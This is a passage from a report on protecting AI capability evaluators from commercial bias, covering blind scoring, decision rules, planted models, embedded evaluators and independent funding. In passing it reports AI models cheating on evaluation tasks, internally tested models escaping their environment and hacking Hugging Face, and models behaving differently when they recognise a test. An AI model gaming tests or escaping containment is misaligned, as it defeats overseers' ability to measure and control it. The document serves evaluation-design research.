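The evaluators then write down which tasks they will use, how much elicitation they will do, when they will stop, and which results lead to which verdict. Otherwise they could choose their rules to suit the results, perhaps without noticing. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this in AI models that were asked to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activities it had rated more highly in a separate conversation, with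 a correlation of 0.82 between ratings and choices. When the model could use a clock's digits as a source of randomness, it often decided what the digits meant after reading them, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a coin flip, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14.

A decision rule states in advance what criterion the evaluators will use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard behind the checklist mentioned earlier, gives two invented examples. In one, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, while a higher score calls for more testing. In the other, a company moves a model to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as raising novices' performance by 30 percentage points. Under the second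 rule, a model that helped novices enormously but met no other condition would stay at the lower level. A company could fix this weakness by adding that one extreme result is enough to move a model to the higher level.

A stopping rule is just as important, because an evaluator who hopes for a low result may give up early, and one who expects danger may carry on until something works. The rule might require 12 person-days of elicitation, and more if the score is still rising by then. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a related system in which automated tests take a few days, and surprising or worrying results trigger more intensive tests that can last several weeks.

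Evaluators also need to keep the problems they practise on separate from the ones they report results for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments. Its *Best Practice* guidance for outside evaluators suggests using 70–80% of the problems to develop prompts and keeping the rest for the final test. Otherwise the prompts may fit the test problems too closely and make the model look more capable than it is.

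Evaluators can do most of the work on these rules before the model arrives, so it needn't use up testing time. UK AISI approves its methods, and even a draft report, before it starts work on a new model. A draft that already contained a verdict could lead evaluators to expect that verdict, so they should prepare a version for each possible one.

Fixed rules can fail when a model does something nobody foresaw, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by cheating so often on METR's tasks. McCaslin and colleagues accept that evaluators may change an interpretation later if they disclose the change. Expectations about a model's score can also influence the rules. If the last model scored 45% and everyone expects the next to score about 55%, the people writing the rules may be tempted to set the threshold at 60%. Filing the rules with an outside body before the company finishes training the model would make this harder,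 though not impossible.

### Hiding which model wrote an answer

Assigning a code name takes almost no effort, but if the company is testing only one model, everybody will know which model the name refers to. The information manager therefore mixes in older models under their own code names.

Older models also give the evaluators something to compare the new one with. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three AI graders scored 1,602 pieces of scientific work by nine models without knowing which model had produced each piece. The graders broadly agreed on how the models ranked but not on how good the work was. Depending on the grader, zero, one or two models reached the score for acceptable work. A capability threshold concerns the absolute level, where the graders disagreed, so comparing a new model with older ones of known ability is safer than relying on its score alone.

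Code names mainly shield the people who score the answers. The people who do the elicitation will probably see through a code name within hours, since they can talk to the model and will notice if it is better than anything on the market.

For blind scoring, the information manager collects the answers, removes model names and other obvious clues, labels each answer with a random code, and shuffles them. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar set-up in which each grader sees the answers in a different order and none can open the key to the codes. Brueckner and colleagues also redacted company names and withheld the cost of each run, but a model's writing style could still reveal its identity. AI graders may be especially good at identifying models this way. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that they recognise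 models from their own family and score them more favourably.

A company could measure this leak by asking graders, once they have finished scoring, which answers they think came from the new model. Let h be the share of the new model's answers that they correctly attribute to it, and f the share of older models' answers that they wrongly attribute to it. Suppose they take b points off the danger score of any answer they believe is the new model's. The new model's average then falls by bh and the older models' average by bf, so the comparison between them is wrong by

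b(h − f).

Without blinding, h is 1 and f is 0, so the error is b. If graders recognise 60% of the new model's answers and mistake 30% of the older ones for it, the error falls to 0.3b, so even imperfect blinding can remove most of the bias from the comparison.

Experiments on AI graders provide the most direct evidence so far that knowing the stakes can change a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI graders whether each of 1,520 answers was safe. One version of the instructions included a sentence saying that high scores would lead to the tested model's deployment to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had expected this sentence to make graders stricter, but on one set of subtly harmful answers it reduced the share they flagged by 4 to 10 percentage points. The most affected grader flagged 23% instead of 33%, and a search of its written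 reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

The effect was smaller or less consistent on clearly safe and clearly harmful answers, which fits the forensic finding that context matters most in close cases. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found a similar pattern when researchers gave AI graders a more lenient rubric. One grader changed 50% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases and 30% on clear ones, but for another grader the gap was only three percentage points.

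Gupta and colleagues used AI graders that are now quite old, and people may react differently. Their headline count, 58 of 72 comparisons leaning towards leniency, also includes comparisons that showed no change. But an AI grader doesn't need information about a launch, so evaluators can leave it out of the grader's instructions with no downside.

Withholding information that could bias a grader is more reliable than telling the grader to be fair. Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a file of answers and asked them to pick the best answer to each question. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four models. Both agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models. Telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed this bias in Claude Code but not in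 Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

### Recording, repeating and unmasking

Once the scores are in, the lead evaluator applies the decision rule and records a verdict and a probability that the model is above the capability threshold. The information manager waits until both are recorded before revealing the model's identity, the previous model's results and the company's internal tests. The launch date and revenue forecast stay hidden, because the evaluators don't need them to finish their work.

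Recording a judgment takes minutes. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a university examiner marked 35 anonymised exam papers before looking at the AI system's marks, kept the two sets in separate spreadsheets, and compared them only when both were final. This relied on the examiner's self-discipline. At an AI company, the information manager should hold the files so that nobody can look early.

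The release committee should receive both this first judgment and any later one. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, delaying the extra facts did little to protect people's final assessments, so a company that kept only the final assessment would lose much of the benefit of shielding.

A second evaluator then applies the same rule to the same answers without knowing the first verdict. People who start from someone else's answer can become more confident in it just by checking it. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants saw an AI model's answers and could research the questions online. They became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. Every participant saw an answer first, so the experiment doesn't show how much better they would have done without one.

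The second judgment might take an expert a day or two, and the company should expect disagreements, because firearms examiners disagreed far more often when they checked each other's work blind. Colleagues who share an office can easily learn of the first verdict, so the second evaluator should come from another team or organisation. This check won't catch poor elicitation, because both evaluators read the same answers. If the company has the resources, the second evaluator should also spend some time testing the model.

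After unmasking, anyone who changes a score or a verdict logs the old value, the new value, the reason, and the information that prompted the change. The log can reveal a pattern over many evaluations, though it doesn't prevent a biased change. If changes were equally likely in either direction, the chance that at least nine out of ten would favour clearance would be about 1%. Such a pattern could have an innocent explanation, for instance if unmasking often revealed that models had cheated. The log also depends on people being honest about when they made up their minds.

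Only the release committee weighs the commercial facts. If it also makes the final capability judgment, as at OpenAI, it could make and record that judgment before discussing the release plan. This adds only one agenda item, but it won't shield company leaders who already know the launch date, so they should have to explain in writing any departure from the evaluators' recorded judgment.

### Planted models

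The information manager occasionally includes a model whose capability the company already knows, and the evaluators test it as if it were new. It could be an older model that the company has already placed above the capability threshold, with its safeguards switched off, or one well below the threshold. If the evaluators wrongly clear a model above the threshold, the company can discover the error before it harms anyone.

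A small number of planted dangerous models can rule out only high miss rates. In the earlier invented example, evaluators with a decision criterion of 1.5 missed 31% of dangerous models. They would have a 0.69⁸, or about 5%, chance of catching eight planted models in a row. A perfect record on eight would therefore be fairly good evidence that evaluators weren't that lenient. Ruling out a miss rate of 16% with the same confidence would take 18 planted models. Few companies could manage that many, since each one needs days of expert elicitation. Batches of archived answers would take much less work, but they would test only the graders.

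Evaluators may recognise an old model, especially one they have tested before, so the manager should record their suspicions, as the Houston laboratory does. A dangerous model without safeguards also needs tight security.

Bias probably matters most for models close to the capability threshold, but a company can be confident about a model's ability only if the model is far from it. A planted borderline case therefore has no known right answer. The manager could instead resubmit the same borderline answers under new code names, sometimes just before a launch and sometimes when none is planned. If graders were repeatedly more lenient before launches, the company would have good evidence of drift.

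### A biology evaluation with 21 days to go

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in 21 days and must judge whether the model could meaningfully help a novice recover a virus. Evaluators give the model 60 laboratory problems of the kind beginners get stuck on, and graders decide whether each answer would enable a novice to solve the problem. All the numbers are invented.

Without shielding, the evaluators learn the launch date at a staff meeting, where they also hear that a rival will release a model the following week. The chief executive expects "the same result as last time", when the company cleared the model's predecessor. A week later the graders have judged 26 of the 60 answers helpful, but nobody has decided how many would be alarming. Someone rechecks the 26 and finds six with small errors that might stop a novice, so the count drops to 20. Nobody rechecks the 34 answers judged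 unhelpful, although a novice could have got useful help in some of those cases by asking one more question.

The team reasons that a model that fails two times out of three isn't much help, and cancels a second week of elicitation because the result now looks reassuring. A second evaluator hears that the count is 20 and "looks fine", reads a few answers, and agrees. The release committee receives a one-word verdict, "below". Nobody has lied, and each choice is defensible, but they all favour clearance. If someone had also rechecked the failures and reclassified five as successes, the count would have been 25.

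Under the protocol, the information manager tells the evaluators that they have ten working days, that biology comes first, and that the company won't train the model further after testing. The manager also asks the chief executive not to share any expectations. The evaluators have already written these rules:

- They will develop their prompts on 180 practice problems and use the other 60 only for the final test.
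- If at least half of the 60 answers would help a novice, they will report that the model is above the capability threshold. If fewer than 30% would, they will report that it is below.
- Anything in between means "cannot rule out" and calls for five more working days of elicitation.
- Any recheck must cover failures as well as successes.

After six days of elicitation, the manager mixes the 60 answers with 30 from each of two older models, one that the company cleared and one that it placed above the capability threshold. Three graders score all 120 answers without knowing which model wrote them. At eight minutes an answer, a figure from one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample reports, this takes each grader two working days, instead of one for the 60 answers alone.

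They judge 26 of the new model's 60 answers helpful, or 43%. The older model that the company cleared scored 20% and the other older model scored 67%, so the new model is almost exactly halfway between them. With only 60 problems, its true rate could plausibly be between 31% and 56%.

The lead evaluator records "cannot rule out" and a 55% probability that the model is above the capability threshold. The second evaluator, who hasn't seen these answers, records the same verdict with a probability of 65%. The manager then reveals that the model is a modest update of one the company had cleared, and shares the earlier model's detailed scores. The lead evaluator lowers the probability to 40% and logs the reason. The committee sees all three figures and knows that the 40% already takes the earlier model into account, so it doesn't count that evidence twice.

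Ten of the 15 working days before the launch have passed. The extra elicitation would take the other five and leave the committee no time to consider the results. The committee could postpone the launch, or keep the date and apply the stronger safeguards as if the model had crossed the capability threshold. It could also skip the extra testing and launch as planned, but it would have to openly overrule a written rule.

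The protocol can't settle whether this model is dangerous, but it does convey the evaluators' doubt to the committee. The written rule would achieve much of this even without shielding. The unshielded team's count of 20 is 33%, which the rule would also have classed as "cannot rule out".

Ten working days is more than some outside evaluators get. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. In a window that short, evaluators would need their rules and graders ready on the first day.

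### What evaluators already do

Evaluators already follow parts of this protocol, though often for other reasons. Planning in advance is the best established part. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the methods before testing starts. It also tells evaluators to record each change to a test, along with its reason and effect, and to use the same graders and scoring rules for every model. But its guidance covers automated tests and leaves out how to interpret results, where evaluators have the most discretion.

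In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to disclose whether they decided before or after testing which score ranges would be alarming, whether human graders worked blind, and how long staff had to consider the results. A company can meet the blinding requirement by admitting that its graders knew which answers came from the model, so the standard encourages blind scoring without requiring it.

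UK AISI uses one code name for each major AI company and another for each testing exercise, and it limits information to named groups of staff. It does this for security, so the testers may still know exactly which model they are testing. It also runs its tests on publicly available models for comparison. UK AISI described these practices before February 2025 and may have changed them since.

SecureBio keeps some test questions private, and for others it withholds the answers from AI companies. This stops companies from training their models on the tests, but it doesn't shield SecureBio's evaluators. Its published principles cover funding and control over the analysis, but don't mention blind scoring or release dates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise focuses on independence, with terms such as editorial control and no payment that depends on the outcome.

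Outside evaluators often receive information that the protocol would delay or rephrase. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the version it understood to be the representative launch candidate. An information manager could call this the final version. UK AISI asks companies for their internal test results to help calibrate its own. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores, because a large difference may mean that someone has set the model up badly. This check is useful, but it lets evaluators see the company's results before they have reached their own view. The manager could make the comparison and tell them only if something seems wrong with the set-up.

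No AI company or government institute is publicly known to hide release dates from its evaluators. None of these documents describes blind verification of a capability verdict, or planted models that evaluators believe are real.

### When everyone knows the launch date

Blind scoring keeps a launch date from biasing the score of a particular answer, even if the date is public. A grader may know that a model called Astra is due out on Friday without knowing whether Astra wrote the answer on the screen. Graders might still score every answer too low because they know that one of the models is about to launch. In that case, the older model that is known to be dangerous would also score unusually low, which would warn the company that something was wrong.

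Other information is easier to keep from evaluators than the release date, and some of it probably does more harm. Evaluators can infer from the date that the company is in a hurry, but if they hear a chief executive's prediction, they learn which answer the company wants.

| Can the information manager hide it? | From people who do the elicitation | From people who score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which model they are dealing with | Not for long | Mostly, though style can leak |
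| Launch date | Sometimes | Sometimes, but they can't link it to an answer |
| Internal expectations | Yes, if senior staff cooperate | Yes, if senior staff cooperate |
| Another evaluator's verdict | Yes, until they record their own | Yes |
| Who pays them | No | No |
| That the company wants to release models | No | No |

The protocol is weakest at elicitation, because the people who do it know which model they have and may well know when it launches. A fixed amount of effort and a stopping rule limit how much this knowledge can affect their work, but no rule can make someone try an imaginative prompt near the end. An outside team that doesn't know the company's plans could do part of the elicitation.

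A company that isn't ready for the whole protocol could start with a written decision rule, blind scoring and a recorded first judgment. These steps take little extra staff time and still work when the launch date is public. It could add planted models later, since they cost the most and take years to produce a useful record.

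## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

In 2026, AI companies began giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Under this arrangement, called an embedded assessment, evaluators can read internal documents, question staff and sit in on meetings, so a company could not hide a launch date from them for long. This change in AI policy runs counter to forensic reform, which aims to have examiners know less about a case.

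### Why evaluators are getting more context

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models over the internet, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

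A fingerprint examiner receives an existing print and answers one question about it. Embedded evaluators have to find out what a company does with its models, without knowing beforehand where the important evidence is. Context helps people search for evidence, but it can distort how they judge it. An evaluation involves both searching and judging, so AI policy and forensic reform conflict less than they seem to.

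They also mostly concern different questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators examine how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, and whether its models stay aligned with its intentions throughout training. It leaves out tests of the final model before release, because those usually need only remote access. A company could therefore embed evaluators to study its internal practices and still shield the people who judge its biology tests. The two kinds of work can overlap, though. METR reviewed whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research as part of a long assessment with extensive access to the company's private data.

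### From short visits to longer stays

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

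In September, Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not its competitors did. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

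METR was already working at Anthropic by then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

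Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information. In the assessment it published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had required redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

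OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

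A team of six from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it has learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

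OpenAI says these initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They don't put outsiders in charge of deciding whether a model has crossed OpenAI's thresholds for biology or cybersecurity, so OpenAI could still shield the people who make that decision.

### What evaluators gain and lose by being there

Remote evaluators mostly see what they ask for, and they can't ask for something they don't know exists. Charnock and colleagues argue that staff who build and run a system know things nobody has written down, and that on-site evaluators can more easily follow up when an answer raises a new question. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood asked how the company had put together the datasets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

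The same advantage could matter in a biology evaluation. Suppose an evaluator hears over lunch that the model gives much better laboratory advice when engineers connect it to a particular database. A remote evaluator would probably have tested the model without the database and underrated it, even if the company had never tried to hide this.

It is also harder for a company to deliberately conceal things from evaluators who work inside it. Evaluators can compare what managers tell them with what they see, and employees may informally mention concerns that they haven't raised with management. A company that wanted to mislead its embedded evaluators would need many more people to keep the secret. METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report has already had a similar benefit, because the public learned that the company was less certain than the published version suggested.

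These arguments are convincing, but a few assessments can't show how large the benefits are. A better test would be to give an embedded team and a remote team the same question and compare their findings.

The drawback is that an evaluator who hears about the database over lunch may also hear that the launch is in three weeks and that everyone is counting on it. Apollo's staff, for example, will spend four months among the people whose models they are assessing, and will presumably befriend some of them. This may make them more lenient, though months of listening to worried engineers could also make an evaluator stricter.

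*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. But METR's staff had these ties before working inside AI companies, and would keep them if they went back to remote testing. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

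METR's November verdict is weak evidence against the idea that evaluators who work inside a company come to agree with it. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about the early warning threshold than the company had. Nobody can know whether METR would have been firmer without those weeks, or whether it would have seen enough to reach any conclusion.

Embedding also requires people who are in short supply. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations can do this work, and that these organisations may have to take staff off pre-release tests to do it. A company's internal practices might then get more scrutiny while its dangerous capability evaluations get less.

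### Resident inspectors in nuclear power and banking

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at operating power plants, where they see the same managers and engineers every day.

Regulators have long worried that such inspectors will grow too close to the people they inspect. The Commission has traditionally moved them to another plant within about seven years, and American bank regulators also rotate the examiners who lead supervision of large banks. US law bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank for one year after supervising it.

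Rotation reduces the influence of friendship, but it does little about deadlines, since a new evaluator would probably hear about the launch in the first week. Seven years between rotations is also far too long for AI companies, which can release several models in a year. Evaluators who moved between companies more often would take commercial secrets with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. An organisation such as METR could more easily rotate its people between embedded and remote work, without sending them straight to a rival.

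Outside review is more useful for thinking about shielding. When a resident inspector's finding looks serious, a panel of officials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office and headquarters considers how significant it is. The inspector contributes knowledge of the plant, and people who don't work there every day help decide what the finding means. The panel isn't shielded, however, since its members know which plant they are discussing and can guess what a shutdown would cost.

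Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also have legal powers that embedded AI evaluators lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, may be a closer comparison. A country has to consent to each inspector, partly to protect its industrial secrets, and can send representatives to accompany them. But some outside review of AI companies will soon be compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. They worry that embedding evaluators on the companies' terms will lead to capture, in which evaluators come to serve the industry they are supposed to check.

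### Separating investigators from judges

An AI company could try to get the benefits of both context and shielding by dividing the work. Investigators inside the company would have full context, run the tests, follow up leads and compile a file. Judges who never enter the company would then read a filtered version and decide whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. The filtered version would include the transcripts, the elicitation methods, the number of testing days and any known faults in the tests, but leave out the launch date, the revenue forecast and the investigators' own verdict.

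In the earlier biology example, graders judged 26 of the model's 60 answers helpful, which meant "cannot rule out". Suppose an embedded investigator had heard about the useful database before the final test and connected it to the model, and the count had been 33. The written rule would class that result, 55%, as above the capability threshold. The investigator's inside knowledge would have produced better evidence. The judges would see the 33 answers and how the investigators obtained them, but they would not know that the chief executive hoped for "the same result as last time", so that hope could not influence their reading of the evidence.

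The filter could also remove information the judges need. Suppose the company plans to launch the model with a manufacturer of automated laboratory equipment. An email about the deal looks like commercial information, so a hurried information manager deletes it. But the email also includes the fact that the company has trained the model to operate the equipment, an ability that could put the model at OpenAI's Critical level. The judges might decide that the model was below Critical without realising that nobody had tested this ability.

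The manager should have removed the deal and kept the training. Rewriting a mixed document is safer than deleting it, but it takes time and a manager who understands both the biology and the business.

The amount of filtering error that a company can tolerate depends on how much the launch information distorts judgment. Let d be the share of dangerous models that investigators would miss if they made the final judgment themselves, and s the share that shielded judges would miss with a complete file. Suppose the filter removes decisive evidence for a share m of dangerous models, and that the judges then always clear the model. The judges would miss a total share of s + m(1 − s), so dividing the work reduces the number of missed models only if

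m < (d − s) / (1 − s).

If knowing about the launch moved the decision criterion from 1 to 1.5 in the earlier invented example, d would be 31% and s 16%, so the division would do more harm than good if the filter removed decisive evidence in more than 18% of dangerous cases. If the criterion moved only to 1.1, investigators would miss about 18% of dangerous models, and the threshold for the filter would fall to 3%. Since nobody knows how large the drift is, a company shouldn't assume that a rough filter is better than none.

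Judges also can't correct for tests that the investigators never ran. If investigators stopped early because they hoped for a quick clearance, the judges could ask for more work, but like remote evaluators, they wouldn't know what to ask for.

Investigators can also influence the verdict through their analysis. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny, other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An investigator who put only one of these figures in the file would be making much of the judges' decision for them, so judges should receive the whole range.

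Dividing the work suits biology and cybersecurity better than the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. This makes it very hard to say in advance which facts belong in the file. For this risk, the people with the most context should probably make the judgment, despite the risk of bias.

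METR already has some of what this arrangement would need. It shares evaluation timelines and the developer's identity only with the researchers directly involved, who use code names, according to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026). Other METR staff might therefore be able to act as judges. After the March assessment, METR's employee gave Anthropic a full 26-page report, while some METR staff received a redacted version, according to *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*.

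But redacting a report for secrecy may remove technical details that a judge needs and leave in remarks that could bias the judge. And if an access term like Apollo's rule about conversations with employees also applied to a judge's file, judges might never see some of the information that evaluators enter a company to find. So although the company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, it shouldn't control the filter.

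After the judges record their verdict, investigators could check the filter by reading the judges' reasons alongside the filtered file and pointing out any missing facts. The judges would then record a second verdict, and the release committee would see both. An investigator who disliked the first verdict might use this step to lobby for a different one, so the log should show exactly what the investigator added.

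### Raising the alarm before a release

Shielding could be dangerous if evaluators who don't know the release plan fail to warn anyone in time. Suppose evaluators are halfway through reviewing a worrying file on Thursday, and the company plans to launch the model on Friday. Evaluators who knew about the launch would call someone that evening, while shielded ones might finish the file carefully and report on Monday.

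The simplest solution is for the company to commit not to release a model until the judges have recorded their verdict. The judges then don't need to know the release date, because the launch has to wait for them. They should also have a written rule that any result above a certain level goes to the release committee the same day, regardless of the launch date.

A company could break its commitment or bring a launch forward. Embedded investigators would be well placed to notice, because they would know both the release plan and the state of the evaluation. If there are no embedded investigators, the information manager should have to tell the judges the release date whenever the launch might come before their verdict. This might bias them, but a slightly biased warning is better than one that arrives after the release. Otherwise, the manager could tell the judges the date once they have recorded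 their final verdict, so that they can object if the company ignores the verdict.

No one person should be able to suppress an evaluator's warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report to a senior employee responsible for safety, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the longer term, they would have evaluators take particularly serious cases to a government body if the company's own oversight failed. Evaluators could use all these routes without knowing the launch date.

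Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release. An evaluator who planned around the launch could easily test for these risks too late. Regular assessments that aren't tied to releases, like the one METR carried out in early 2026, could catch them sooner.

Even a timely warning is useless if nobody acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't carry much weight in decisions about AI development. Telling evaluators the release date would not give their findings more weight.

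## Independent funding, guaranteed testing time and published evidence

Shielding limits what evaluators know. A company or government could instead change who pays them, how long they have to test a model, and how much of their work others can check. These changes mostly address different causes of error than shielding does, so shielding is worth adding only if some contextual bias remains after they are made.

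### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on changing how auditors are paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that these audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

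Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
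- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, including 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The rechecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

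At the factories in the new system, that figure was about 5%, roughly 80% lower. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest people. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they hadn't randomised it separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because without rechecks a factory could still bribe an assigned auditor, and without random assignment auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. False reporting had been widespread under the old system, even though an audit firm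 couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and auditors who lied could be struck off.

Most of this was deliberate misreporting, such as writing down a legal reading without measuring anything, rather than contextual bias. The rechecks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, as one would expect if auditors were making up safe-looking numbers. Auditors in the new system became far more accurate even though they still knew which factory they were visiting and what the limit was. Better incentives can therefore achieve a lot without shielding when dishonesty is the main problem. The experiment is much weaker evidence about honest experts who have to interpret ambiguous transcripts.

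Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a model's capabilities. For AI evaluations, the nearest equivalents to a recheck are blind verification and planted models of known ability. AI evaluators also write few reports, so a company would need to recheck a larger share of them. If each reading has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the colleges repeat at least one. At the same rate, an evaluator who falsifies three reports has only a 49% chance that at least one is rechecked. Raising that to 89% would mean rechecking about half of all reports.

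### Paying AI evaluators from a common fund

Several proposals would apply part of the Gujarat reform to AI. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for the top companies.

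A company that disliked its results could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory, as American law does for the fees that support oversight of financial auditors. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. This reserve seems essential because it could pay for rechecks like those in Gujarat.

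There is some evidence that the source of payment matters in work that requires more judgment than measuring smoke. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, but judging whether a company will repay its debts is closer to judging an AI model than measuring smoke is.

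AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is more modest. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are testing. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it also says people shouldn't evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. That would remove a direct financial stake, but an evaluator without shares may still want another contract with the company.

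Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, so random assignment would keep pairing the same evaluators with the same companies. Kalkar and colleagues add that the current pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors.

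Shielding would still help evaluators paid from a common fund, though probably less than it would help those hired by the company. In the 2013 experiment on hired experts, the allegiance effect appeared despite equal fees and random assignment. Those experts still thought they worked for one side, which a common fund would prevent. But learning that a suspect confessed can sway even fingerprint examiners, who have no financial interest in the confession. Hearing that everyone expects a model to pass could likewise sway an evaluator paid by a fund.

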